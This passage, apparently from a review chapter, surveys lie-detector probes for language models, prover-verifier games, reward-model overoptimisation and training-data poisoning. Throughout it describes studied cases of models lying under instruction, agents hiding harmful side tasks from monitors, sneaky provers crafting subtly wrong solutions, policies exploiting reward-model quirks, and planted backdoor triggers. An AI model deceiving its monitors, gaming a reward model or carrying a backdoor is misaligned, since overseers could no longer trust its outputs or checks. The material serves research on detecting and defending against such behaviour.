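Sandbagging and Insider Trading include conversations that another model scripted, and in these the deceptive versions tended to look more test-like than the honest ones. A lie detector trained on such data could learn to recognise artificial scenarios. If both versions looked equally test-like, the detector would not have this shortcut, but there would still be the doubt, discussed in the previous section, about whether the model was only playing along. Nguyen and colleagues say that the difference between the deceptive and honest versions needs more investigation. Their probe may partly respond to format, since it mistook some real users'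 mathematics questions for tests, apparently because they resembled benchmark problems.

### Changing the style

A developer can also change the style of the items without changing the property being classified. An honest answer is still honest when a model gives it in the style of a pirate, so a lie detector should still accept it.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tried this with four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give false answers. Kumar trained probes on the activations at the end of each answer. On new answers collected the same way, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight styles, including Shakespearean, robotic and sarcastic, and collected 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers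 in each. The average AUROC fell to 0.652 for the smallest model, 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.609 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the largest.

Kumar's explanation is that the probes had relied on small differences in style between the honest and deceptive answers. Larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, so the new style removes more of those differences. This is plausible, but a classifier given only the words of the original answers scored between about 0.48 and 0.56, so any differences in style must have been of a kind that word counts miss.

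Kumar then retrained the probes for two of the models, adding answers in four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) to the training data. On the four styles left out of training, the average was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. Kumar concludes that narrow training data had caused the fragility.

The extra styles explain only part of the rise from 0.485 to 0.983, because Kumar also moved the largest model's probe from layer 27 to layer 34. At layer 34, a probe trained without the extra styles already averaged 0.921 on the same four unseen styles, so the extra styles account only for the rise from 0.921 to 0.983. The 4-billion-parameter model's average without the extra styles also differs between the two experiments, at about 0.78 in one and 0.916 in the other, and Kumar does not explain why. The benefit is clearest on sarcastic answers, the hardest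 of the unseen styles, where the AUROC rose from about 0.80 to 0.93 for both models.

It is less clear what the retrained probes detect. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers, the model had answered correctly despite being instructed to lie. The original probes flagged these failed lies as reliably as the successful ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both in the two models Kumar examined. This suggests the probes were detecting the instruction to lie, which affects the model's activations whether or not the lie succeeds.

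Adding styles could not remove that tell, because every styled prompt, in training and in testing, still instructed the model either to answer honestly or to give a false answer. Kumar acknowledges that the results favour this reading, and says that settling the question would require examples of deception that no instruction had produced. A style test can only rule out tells that the change of style disrupts.

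### Comparing matched pairs

Matched pairs, such as the risky and harmless requests that Ant Group used to train its filter, are also useful for testing. A classifier that relies only on features the two items share must give both the same verdict, so it gets exactly one of them right and its accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. Developers should therefore also measure the share of pairs in which both verdicts are right, which would be 25% for random guessing and zero for this classifier.

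The method comes from earlier research on text classification, summarised in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a harm filter. Kaushik and colleagues (2020) revised documents just enough to reverse their labels. Classifiers trained on the originals failed on the revisions, and vice versa. Gardner and colleagues (2020) made similar small edits to test items to find where a classifier's verdict changes.

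A weakness of pairs is that the two items may differ in something besides the property. For a lie detector, this is often the wording of the instructions. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much this wording matters. They trained probes for Gemma 2 9B on pairs in which the model's response was the same factual statement and only the instruction before it changed. In the standard pair, one instruction tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers ignored the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would not simply learn whether the statement was true.

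The researchers trained 2,000 probes, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, the layer for 2.7% and the set of facts for 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%. These shares depend partly on how widely they varied each factor, and the sets of facts were fairly similar. Even so, two developers trying to build a general lie detector could get very different results just by wording their instructions differently.

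Across ten deception datasets, the standard pair had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single pair reached 0.721. Picking the best pair for each dataset separately, from 16 that each described a particular kind of deception, gave 0.797. The researchers picked these pairs after seeing the test results, so 0.797 is an upper bound that a developer should not expect to reach. When they picked the best pair on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

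Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect different kinds of deceptive intent, and they advise developers to build one for the kind that worries them most. But a probe might also have learned how its own instructions affect the activations, in which case it would work wherever the test scenario affects them similarly. The standard probe's mistakes are consistent with this. It flagged harmless fiction and a truthful answer from a model that had been told to speak for Boeing and protect the company's reputation. It scored 0.374, worse than guessing, on one set of lies told under pressure.

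A further test supports the researchers' view. They generated examples of the 16 kinds of deception using instructions worded differently from those in training. The probe meant for each kind beat the standard probe for 12 of the 16, so these probes had learned more than the exact wording of the training instructions. The matching probe ranked among the top three for only 8 kinds, which suggests that the kinds overlap. A developer who trains on instruction pairs should still write several pairs for the same property and keep some for testing.

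### Keeping tells out of the training set

Removing the generator's tells while generating the data would be better than finding them afterwards. Two recent projects tried this, and the only evidence for either comes from its developers.

The first is HaloGuard, from Astroware AI, which checks users' requests before a language model answers them. Its developers worried that machine-written prompts are too polished, so a classifier might learn to recognize the polish instead of learning the rules. For each new example, they therefore gave the generator a real prompt, or one from a public benchmark, whose length, tone and vocabulary it should imitate. The generator wrote harmful and harmless requests in matched pairs that shared this style, and each harmless request had a legitimate purpose, such as journalism or legal research. The developers also added the same disguises, such as role-play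 or encoded text, to both harmful and harmless requests.

An early version of the filter showed why harmful and harmless requests need the same treatment. Only the harmful requests in its training data had been translated, so the filter learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It gave the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" a probability of harm close to 1. The harmless requests were then translated as well, and the final version covers 46 languages.

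Some imbalance remains. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes each language as split about evenly between harmful and harmless requests, but its breakdown gives 45.4% harmful for English and 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean together. Harmless requests are the majority in every group of languages, so a classifier using only the language would be most accurate if it accepted everything. The difference could still bias borderline verdicts, this time against English requests.

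The smaller of HaloGuard's two versions averaged an F1 score of 90.9% on seven public benchmarks, compared with 87.0% for the best rival. HaloGuard differs from its rivals in many ways besides imitating real prompts, so this lead does not show that the imitation helped. HaloGuard's style examples also came partly from the training portions of four of those benchmarks, which may have made the test prompts familiar. The larger version had its widest leads, of 8.9 and 7.3 points, on two of those four. Familiarity is probably not the whole explanation, because the larger version also led by 6.4 points on an OpenAI benchmark that is not among the listed sources, and it trailed the best rival on one that is.

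The developers mainly hoped to reduce false rejects, but they give the larger version's false-reject rate as 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another.

The second project is FIBS, a dataset that the research organisation FAR.AI built to train lie detectors. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026, *Telling FIBS*) grouped its 163,016 conversations into 28 families by topic and format. To avoid disputes about intent, they labelled only whether the model's final response contains a statement the model should know is false, usually because it contradicts something earlier in the conversation.

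Most of the conversations end with a question about an earlier answer, such as "Did you answer accurately?" A reply of "Yes" is honest if the earlier answer was true and a lie if it was false. The reverse is true for "No". The researchers included all four combinations, so a probe cannot get the label from the reply alone or from the earlier answer alone. This builds the crossing from the example of model A into the training set. They also balanced the labels exactly and controlled for conversation length and the number of messages.

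Not every family is crossed. In one small family, the honest items are a model's summaries of how-to articles, and the false items are the same model's rewrites of such summaries with errors added. The classifier could therefore learn to identify the false items by traces of rewriting.

A probe could also identify lies by whether the model wrote the text itself. The researchers obtained lies by having several models play games of deception, or by instructing or pressuring them to lie, and recorded what they wrote. If a model's own words appeared mostly in the lies, a probe might learn to recognise those words. To prevent this, Hollinsworth and colleagues supplemented the same families with text that the model had not written.

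It is unclear whether this precaution made a difference. Only two of the models the researchers built probes for had written any of the training set, and they wrote 3% and 0.7% of it. For the others, all the text came from elsewhere, so there was no such cue to remove. Performance kept improving as the training set grew from about 3,000 examples to 153,000, but the researchers drew equally from all 28 families each time, so this result doesn't show whether the mixing helped.

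The finished probes did well. One test used Qwen3.5-397B as an agent, sometimes with secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. The best probe identified the steps that served the side task with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The researchers also tested probes on eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done poorly. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one.

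These scores may not be due entirely to the training set. The researchers also tried a method without a probe, in which they asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two possible replies. This method's median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, slightly above the 0.908 of the probe they compared it with.

Their best evidence against a shortcut in the text comes from two models that deny having the same goal, one lying and the other telling the truth. The transcripts have the same structure, yet the probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Its success must come mostly from the activations, although the activations of two separately trained models may differ in ways unrelated to lying. One could test the mixing directly by training probes for Qwen3.5-122B, which wrote 3% of the training set, with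 and without the added text.

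## When the generator is rewarded for being accepted

The tells described so far were accidents of how a person or a model wrote. A generator rewarded for each accepted item may learn either to make better items or to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Which it learns depends on what else it is rewarded for and on whether the classifier has trained against a generator that looks for such mistakes.

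### Provers and verifiers

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, analysed this situation as a game between two models, a powerful but untrusted prover and a weaker but trusted verifier. The prover examines a problem with a yes-or-no answer and sends the verifier a message about it. The verifier reads the message and as much of the problem as it can handle, then answers yes or no, with yes counting as acceptance. The hope is that the verifier will learn to use the prover's help without having to trust it, much as someone who can't solve a hard puzzle can still check a finished solution.

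A good verifier has two properties, which the researchers took from the theory of computation. Completeness means that when the right answer is yes, some prover can always get the verifier to output yes. Soundness means that no prover can do so when the right answer is no. Neither property is enough alone, since a verifier that always outputs no is sound and one that always outputs yes is complete. Soundness is harder to test because it covers every possible prover, including those that nobody has built.

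Each model learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly it is doing. The verifier's loss and the prover's loss are

L_v = E[−log p_v(y | x, z)]

L_p = E[−log p_v(y′ | x, z)],

where x is the problem, z is the prover's message, y is the right answer and y′ is the answer the prover argues for. The term p_v(y | x, z) is the probability that the verifier gives to the right answer, and E stands for the average over problems and messages. In a yes-or-no problem, y′ is always yes. Suppose the verifier gives yes a probability of 90%. The prover's loss is then about 0.11, whatever the right answer is. The verifier's loss is also 0.11 if the right answer is yes, but it is 2.3 if the right answer is no. The two models therefore cooperate on problems whose answer is yes and compete on the rest.

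### An agreement that anyone can exploit

It might seem safer to give both models the same goal and reward the prover for helping the verifier to be right. Anil and colleagues show what can go wrong with an example small enough to work out by hand, the binary erasure channel. The problem is a single bit, and the right answer is yes if the bit is 1. The verifier can't see the bit. It sees only one token from the prover, who may never send token 1 when the bit is 0 or token 0 when the bit is 1. The prover may send token 2 at any time. Token 1 is therefore proof that the answer is yes, while token 2 proves nothing. (The full version has several free tokens like token 2, all equivalent.)

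Suppose both models are trained to get the answer right. They might learn to use token 1 for yes and token 0 for no. But the prover could also learn to send token 2 whenever the bit is 1, and the verifier could learn to read token 2 as yes. Every answer would be right and both losses would be zero, so training would not push either model to change. A later prover rewarded for getting a yes could then send token 2 every time, and the verifier would accept every time, because it relies on the first prover's habit of sending token 2 only when the bit is 1. Even a pair that had learned to use token 1 could be vulnerable, because the verifier would not have been trained to reject token 2.

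Now suppose that the prover's goal is always to get a yes, and that the verifier starts out reading token 2 as yes. The prover's best policy is to send token 2 whatever the bit is. If both bits are equally common, token 2 now goes with a yes only half the time, so the verifier's best response is to give yes a probability of 50%. Token 1 still can't come from a 0 bit, so the verifier can safely give it 100%. The prover then does better by sending token 1 whenever the bit is 1. Let a be the share of 1 bits for which it has switched to token 1, and suppose it sends token 2 in all other cases. The probability that a token 2 goes with a yes is

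(1 − a) ÷ (2 − a).

This is 50% when a is 0, 33% when a is 0.5 and 9% when a is 0.9. Each step towards token 1 makes token 2 less convincing, which is a reason to take the next step. When a reaches 1, the verifier accepts only token 1, and no prover can send that token falsely.

### Who moves first

Even with the right incentives, the result depends on which model adapts to the other. In the theory, each player chooses a strategy, which for a neural network means its weights. The players may choose at the same time or one after the other, and the particular problem may appear before, between or after their choices, which gives eight possible orders. At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its strategy, and a player that moves first takes the other's best reply into account.

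| Order of play | Is a sound and complete protocol always an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium sound and complete? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players together, then the problem | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
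| Problem, then both players together | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier's strategy is chosen after the problem is known. If the answer to that problem is yes, "always say yes" has zero loss, although it is useless for the next problem.

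Flood-the-zone, named after the propaganda tactic of putting out so much material that people can't tell what is true, arises when the prover commits to a strategy and the verifier then adapts. In the erasure example, the prover does better by being uninformative. An informative prover would teach the verifier to say no with certainty whenever the bit is 0, making the prover's loss infinite in those cases. If the prover always sends token 2, the verifier can only guess, and the prover's loss is about 0.69 on every problem.

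The coordination problem is a stalemate in which the prover gains nothing by sending proofs because the verifier ignores all messages, and the verifier gains nothing by reading the messages because they carry no information.

Both difficulties disappear when the verifier chooses its rule before the prover moves and before the problem is revealed. The prover will respond to any rule with the best attack on it, so the verifier can reach zero loss only by choosing a rule that no prover can fool.

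Anil and colleagues prove the results in the table for an idealised problem, assuming that the available strategies include a sound and complete verifier. For the erasure channel, they also analyse gradient descent, the usual training method, which changes a model in small steps that reduce its loss. They prove that when the two models learn together, gradient descent reaches the sound protocol, provided that the verifier learns much faster than the prover and that a small adjustment to the verifier's loss keeps it from becoming completely certain. They also prove that when the prover moves first, gradient descent leads it to send only free tokens. For the two verifier-first orders, they show only that training converges from a nearby starting point. No theorem covers large neural networks on realistic tasks or establishes that a sound verifier exists for a property such as harmlessness or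 honesty.

### Attacking a frozen verifier

High accuracy during training is poor evidence of soundness, because the verifier might be recognising a telltale pattern in the prover's messages. Anil and colleagues therefore froze each trained verifier and attacked it, both by training the prover further against it and by adjusting the message directly, without the prover, to raise the probability of a yes. For comparison, they also attacked verifiers trained alongside a fully collaborative prover.

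The experiments used two tasks. One was the erasure channel, with small neural networks as players. In the other, FindThePlus, each image was a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares containing a single plus sign, and the prover's task was always to convince the verifier that the plus was blue. The verifier could examine only parts of the image, so it relied on the prover for a location to check. The prover sent the location of the plus if it was blue, and otherwise the location of the most convincing patch.

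Verifiers with adversarial training had a recall of 1.0 against both attacks on both tasks. In the tables, their precision was 1.0 in three of the four cases and 0.99 in the other, the direct attack on messages in FindThePlus. Verifiers with collaborative training also had a recall of 1.0, but their precision in the tables was 0 in all four cases.

Those zeros can't be precision. Anil and colleagues treat yes as the positive verdict, so recall is the share of true yes cases that the verifier accepts, and precision is the share of its acceptances that are right. A verifier that accepts every true yes therefore has a precision above 0. For example, given 100 problems whose answer is yes and 100 whose answer is no, a verifier that accepts all 200 has a recall of 1.0, a precision of 0.5 and a specificity (the share of no cases it rejects) of 0. The captions use the term specificity, so the column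 headings are probably wrong. The correction makes little difference to the high scores, because on balanced data with perfect recall a specificity of 0.99 implies a precision of about 0.99. But it shows that the collaborative verifiers failed by accepting every false claim.

The contrast is large, but the FindThePlus figures come from the best of four training runs. The verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and the researchers reported results from the point when it did best against the direct attack on messages. A developer facing an unfamiliar attack could not choose the point that way. Both tasks also have a simple, sound rule that the verifier can learn.

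Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, set up a similar contest for a different purpose. A generator makes images, a classifier learns to tell them from real ones, and the generator learns to make images that the classifier accepts. The classifier's best estimate that an image is real is p_real ÷ (p_real + p_gen), where p_real is how likely the image is to come from the real collection and p_gen is how likely it is to come from the generator. If the generator succeeds completely, the two are equal and the estimate is 50% for every image, which leaves the developer with an excellent generator but a useless classifier. A prover-verifier game can avoid this outcome because its labels record whether each answer is right. A wrong answer remains wrong however closely it resembles a right one, so the verifier may still have something to detect. This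 protection is missing when labels record only the source, as in *Can machines reason non-verbally?*. Detectors of AI-made images cannot avoid such labels, since their purpose is to identify the source.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried the idea at OpenAI with language models from the GPT-4 family, using grade-school mathematics problems. The prover was one model with two roles, set by its instructions. It earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. A program labelled each solution correct or incorrect by comparing its final answer with the known answer, so the labels did not depend on the role.

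Training ran in rounds, with the verifier going first in each. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones by minimising

−log σ(V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂)),

where V is its score, z₁ is a correct solution to problem x, z₂ is an incorrect one, and σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−t) turns the difference into a probability. Its training examples came from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers then trained the prover against that verifier. Both models started again from their original state in the next round, so only the collection of examples carried over.

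The prover's reward depended on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If V′ was zero or less, the reward was −1. If V′ was positive, the reward was V′ for a solution that fitted the prover's role and −V′ for one that did not. So when a helpful prover wrote a convincing but wrong solution, its penalty grew with the verifier's score.

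The sneaky solutions became subtler. An early one, about how much lemonade a seller had left, rambled about the seller's motives. A later one calculated what two flatmates would pay to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet a gallon. It set out every step neatly but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so after rounding up it included the cost of four gallons instead of three.

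To test the verifiers, the researchers trained new provers either to play only the sneaky role or to maximise the verifier's score. These provers generally needed more training steps to exploit verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, none found an exploit within 8,000 steps against verifiers whose original training used a hundredth as much computation as the prover's. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computation remained exploitable until the fifth round. Much smaller verifiers made training unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. The researchers suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very like itself, but they could not rule out poor settings as the cause.

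The team also wanted solutions that people could check. It collected 15,983 judgements from contractors, who had 45 seconds for each solution. Training a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder to judge, and late in training they became largely unintelligible. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds, and by the end contractors could check them about as well as those of the original model, which was much less accurate. The contractors also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, but that finding comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue may have affected the result.

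Training for easier checking lowered accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy in that experiment at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correct answers.

The verifier could also judge a solution by which role had written it, because helpful solutions were mostly right and sneaky ones mostly wrong. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to identify the role behind each solution. Its AUROC was close to 1 at the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last, so by then the roles no longer differed in ways that were easy to detect. Under a different reward, which gave a flat penalty to any solution that did not fit its role, the two roles quickly developed distinct styles and remained easy to tell apart. The number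 of steps the sneaky prover needed did not rise consistently in that version. The researchers attribute this to the verifier having learned to recognise style, which fits the evidence, though they did not tune that version thoroughly. An adversary therefore helps a verifier only if its examples are hard to distinguish from honest ones by anything other than correctness.

The method needs problems with known answers, and the evidence for it comes from one fairly easy set of problems. Checking against the answer key also misses flawed reasoning that reaches the right number. Kirchner and colleagues' proof that verifier-first equilibria are sound and complete applies only to provers that could produce any solution, which no real model can.

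Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the prover's work between a solver and a translator. The solver learns only to get the right answer. The translator rewrites the solution in a form that the verifier can check, and is penalised if it changes the answer. A sneaky version of the translator receives the right answer and has to argue convincingly for a wrong one. If the solver was wrong, the ordinary translator loses reward for being convincing, so it does not learn to make the solver's mistakes convincing.

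On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time, the combined system 56.9%, and the researchers' own version of the ordinary game 22.3%. That comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have been another main cause of its low score. They observed that the translations became shorter and better structured over the rounds, but they ran no tests with people, so it is still unknown whether anyone can check them more easily.

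### Optimising against a fixed scorer

Most open-ended requests have no answer key, so developers train a reward model to judge the answers. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score, with the same kind of loss as Kirchner's verifier. The developer then freezes the reward model and trains a language model to maximise

R(x, y) − β × KL,

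where R is the score for answer y to request x, KL measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for moving. The classifier moves first here, as the theory recommends. But a reward model that has learned only from ordinary answers has had no preparation for what the language model will do in reply.

A simple case shows how score and quality come apart. Suppose that a model's ordinary answers deserve 5 points and that one answer in 20 is good and deserves 8. The reward model scores all of these correctly, but one answer in 10,000 is worthless and has some quirk that earns it 10. The developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. (The figures are invented.)

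| Answers generated | Average score of the answer kept | Average quality of the answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.15 | 5.15 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 10,000 | 9.3 | 2.9 |

The reward model is right about 9,999 answers in 10,000, so an ordinary test would show almost no errors. Light selection on its score improves the answers, but heavy selection picks out the rare bad ones that it wrongly scores highly. Reinforcement learning can reach these sooner, because each high score makes similar answers more likely. The score keeps rising throughout, so the problem can't be detected from the score alone.

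Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave researchers a standard way to study this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement and labels the examples used to train a second reward model. Researchers optimise a language model against the second model and measure its real quality with the gold model. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues used this method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) and found that a conventionally trained language model did best after about 50 steps. After three times as many steps, its answers scored lower on the gold model, though many were still good, with only minor quirks such as too much formatting. The damage was much greater when Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover for the verifier's score alone. Against the less robust verifiers, training eventually left fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions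 correct.

A developer can limit the damage by raising β, stopping training early, or holding out a second classifier for a final check, but none of these fixes the reward model.

### Training reward models against attacks

Bukharin and colleagues, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, built an adversary to find the quirks. It is a language model that learns from two reward models, the target R₁ and a second opinion R₂. Its reward for an answer is

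R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above a threshold, and R₁ − C otherwise.

The threshold is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same request. The constant C ensures that an answer below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it, and λ is greater than 1, which puts more weight on a low score from the second reward model. The adversary is therefore trained to find answers that the target scores above average and the second model scores very low.

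Human judges confirmed that these attacks worked on three leading reward models. They agreed that the adversary's answer was worse in 100% of pairs for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model. Each model gave high scores to a different kind of bad answer: answers that merely repeated the request for Skywork's model, long answers with gibberish in the middle for NVIDIA's smaller model, and answers without punctuation for its larger one.

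The researchers then added about 1,000 such answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer labelled as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch. Finding these examples by hand, round after round, would have taken far more work. But the procedure assigns the labels automatically, and their accuracy depends on the second reward model being right. In the experiments with a gold model, the more the two reward models disagreed about one of the adversary's answers, the worse that answer tended to be (a correlation of −0.70). For ordinary answers, disagreement was almost unrelated to quality (−0.05). The labels are therefore plausible for extreme cases, but the method can't find an answer that both reward models wrongly score highly.

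After two rounds, the adversary could no longer find successful attacks. Language models trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a conventional reward model. The gain was mostly in stability, since the best quality reached in the experiments with a gold model rose only slightly. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training. Adding more than about 1,000 of the adversary's answers made the results worse, probably because the answers were too similar.

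That lack of variety calls for caution, because resisting one kind of attack may not help against another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, measured how far protection against one attack carries over to others. Three of their attacks on reward models edited the worse of two answers to make it outscore the better one. The first introduced typing errors and moved or repeated words, the second swapped tokens using knowledge of the reward model's internals, and the third swapped in words that fitted the context. A separate test inserted an irrelevant sentence into a good answer and counted any rise in its score as a success. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

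| Training against | Typing errors | Token swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Typing errors | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Token swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Several attacks combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training against typing errors gave only slight protection from token swaps, and no method did much against plausible word swaps. Combined training was the best overall, but most of the editing attacks still got through. The attacks succeeded often partly because the attacker could make up to 512 rounds of edits. Combined training did slow the attacks, raising the average number of edits for plausible word swaps, for example, from 49 to 83.

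Tamber and colleagues also trained language models with these reward models. In head-to-head comparisons, answers from models trained with a hardened reward model won about 46% of the time, lost 39% to 43%, and tied the rest. The advantage is statistically significant but small. The judge was another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which may have weaknesses of its own. In a test by Bukharin and colleagues, Llama 405B recognised only 24% of the attacks on NVIDIA's smaller reward model as successful, while human judges recognised 83%.

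*HARVE* (2026) proposes a repair that needs no retraining. A reward model of this kind computes its score by multiplying its internal activations h by a fixed list of weights w and adding up the results. From a small set of good answers paired with answers that exploit the reward model, the method estimates which directions in the activations go with exploitation. If u₁ to u_k are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span them, the new weights are

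w′ = w − Σ (w · u_i) u_i.

After the edit, moving along those directions no longer changes the score. The developers tested eight reward models on 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 kinds of exploit and found severe failures on some kinds. They report that the edit improved resistance more than retraining did and preserved general performance. But it can remove only directions found in the chosen examples, and if a direction also carries information about quality, removing it loses that information too.

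Repairing the reward model does not repair a language model that has already learned from the faulty one. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore correct the reward model first and then use it to retrain the language model.

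## When someone plants examples in the training set

The adversaries described so far had to get past a classifier whose training labels came from its developers. An adversary who poisons the training set often knows what kind of classifier the developer will train on it. The planted examples may be mixed in with attacks collected from users, work bought from contractors, or images from a public generator.

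The simplest method is to plant examples with wrong labels, such as harmful requests marked harmless. An adversary can also plant correctly labeled items whose other features mislead the classifier. A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a feature the adversary chooses in advance, such as a rare phrase or a faint pattern in an image, that makes the finished classifier accept any item containing it. If the developer keeps retraining on new data, an adversary can shift the classifier gradually by making each batch only slightly different from the last.

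| What the adversary plants | Would a label audit find it? | Would an ordinary test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Yes, if there are enough of them | Yes, if they cause enough mistakes |
| Correctly labelled but misleading items | No | Only if some test items lack the misleading feature |
| A hidden trigger | Only if the labels are also wrong | Only if some test items happen to contain the trigger |
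| Gradual drift | Only if the labels are also wrong | Not if the developer renews the test items with each batch |

### How much malicious data a classifier can tolerate

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, looked for the largest share of malicious data that any learning method can withstand. In their model, the developer requests acceptable and unacceptable examples one at a time. Usually a genuine example arrives, but with probability β the adversary may substitute any item at all. The adversary knows the correct rule, how common each kind of item is and the current state of the learning program, and has unlimited computing power. The developer wants the false-accept rate and the false-reject rate both to be below ε. Kearns and Li proved that, for almost any family of rules, no method can guarantee this unless

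β < ε ÷ (1 + ε).

If ε is 5%, the limit is about 4.8%.

The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the developer. Suppose a harm filter has to learn one of two rules. Rule A permits questions about pesticides and forbids questions about fireworks, rule B does the reverse, and the two agree on everything else. Under either rule, the permitted subject makes up 5% of genuine acceptable items, and the forbidden subject makes up 5% of genuine unacceptable ones. The developer collects 2,100 examples with each label, and the adversary supplies 100 of each. (The figures are invented.)

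| Examples in the training set | If rule A is right | If rule B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticides, labelled acceptable | 100 genuine | 100 planted |
| Fireworks, labelled acceptable | 100 planted | 100 genuine |
| Other subjects, labelled acceptable | 1,900 genuine | 1,900 genuine |
| Pesticides, labelled unacceptable | 100 planted | 100 genuine |
| Fireworks, labelled unacceptable | 100 genuine | 100 planted |
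| Other subjects, labelled unacceptable | 1,900 genuine | 1,900 genuine |

The developer sees the same 4,200 examples under either rule, so they can't tell which rule is right. Whatever the filter does with the two subjects, it will misclassify 5% of the acceptable items or 5% of the unacceptable items under at least one of the rules. More examples from the same sources would not help, because the number of planted ones would grow in proportion.

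Random mislabelling does much less damage. If fewer than half of the labels are wrong and the errors fall at random, the right label is still the more common one for each subject, and a learner can find it given enough examples. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient learning methods can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy under these conditions. With an adversary, the error rate essentially cannot be pushed below the share of corrupted examples.

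Staying under the limit does not guarantee success either. Kearns and Li show that, with a large enough training set, a rule that disagrees with nearly as few examples as possible is good enough if β is below ε/4, or 1.25% here. Finding such a rule may take an impractical amount of computation. Training on only one kind of example can lower the limit much further. Suppose the rule accepts items that have a certain combination of features, drawn from a list of n. A method that sees only acceptable examples then can't tolerate a malicious share of ε/(n − 1), which is about 0.26% with 20 features and an ε of 5%.

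These are limits on what a developer can guarantee, not predictions of what a real adversary will achieve. Few adversaries know as much as the one in the model, and the two rules and the mix of items in the proof are chosen to make learning as hard as possible. In the example, one pesticide question with a trustworthy label would show which rule is right, so a small set of examples from a source the adversary cannot reach may be very valuable.

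In another respect, the 4.8% is too reassuring, because it concerns error rates over ordinary items. An adversary may want only a few unusual items accepted, which could require far fewer planted examples and leave the error rates almost unchanged.

### Correct labels that mislead

Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, studied an adversary who, unlike the one in Kearns and Li's model, cannot plant wrong labels. They looked at filters that protect servers from worms, programs that spread by themselves from one machine to another. A system called Polygraph collected samples of a worm's traffic and looked for strings of bytes that appeared in every sample. The filter then rejected any traffic that contained all of these strings. This can work even against a worm that disguises most of its code, because the bytes that exploit the server's weakness have to stay the same.

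But the worm's author writes the samples and can include strings that do nothing. If every sample contains them, Polygraph treats them as part of the worm and misses a later copy that lacks one of them, even though every sample was correctly labeled "worm". The useless strings are tells, like those in machine-written examples, except that the adversary planted them.

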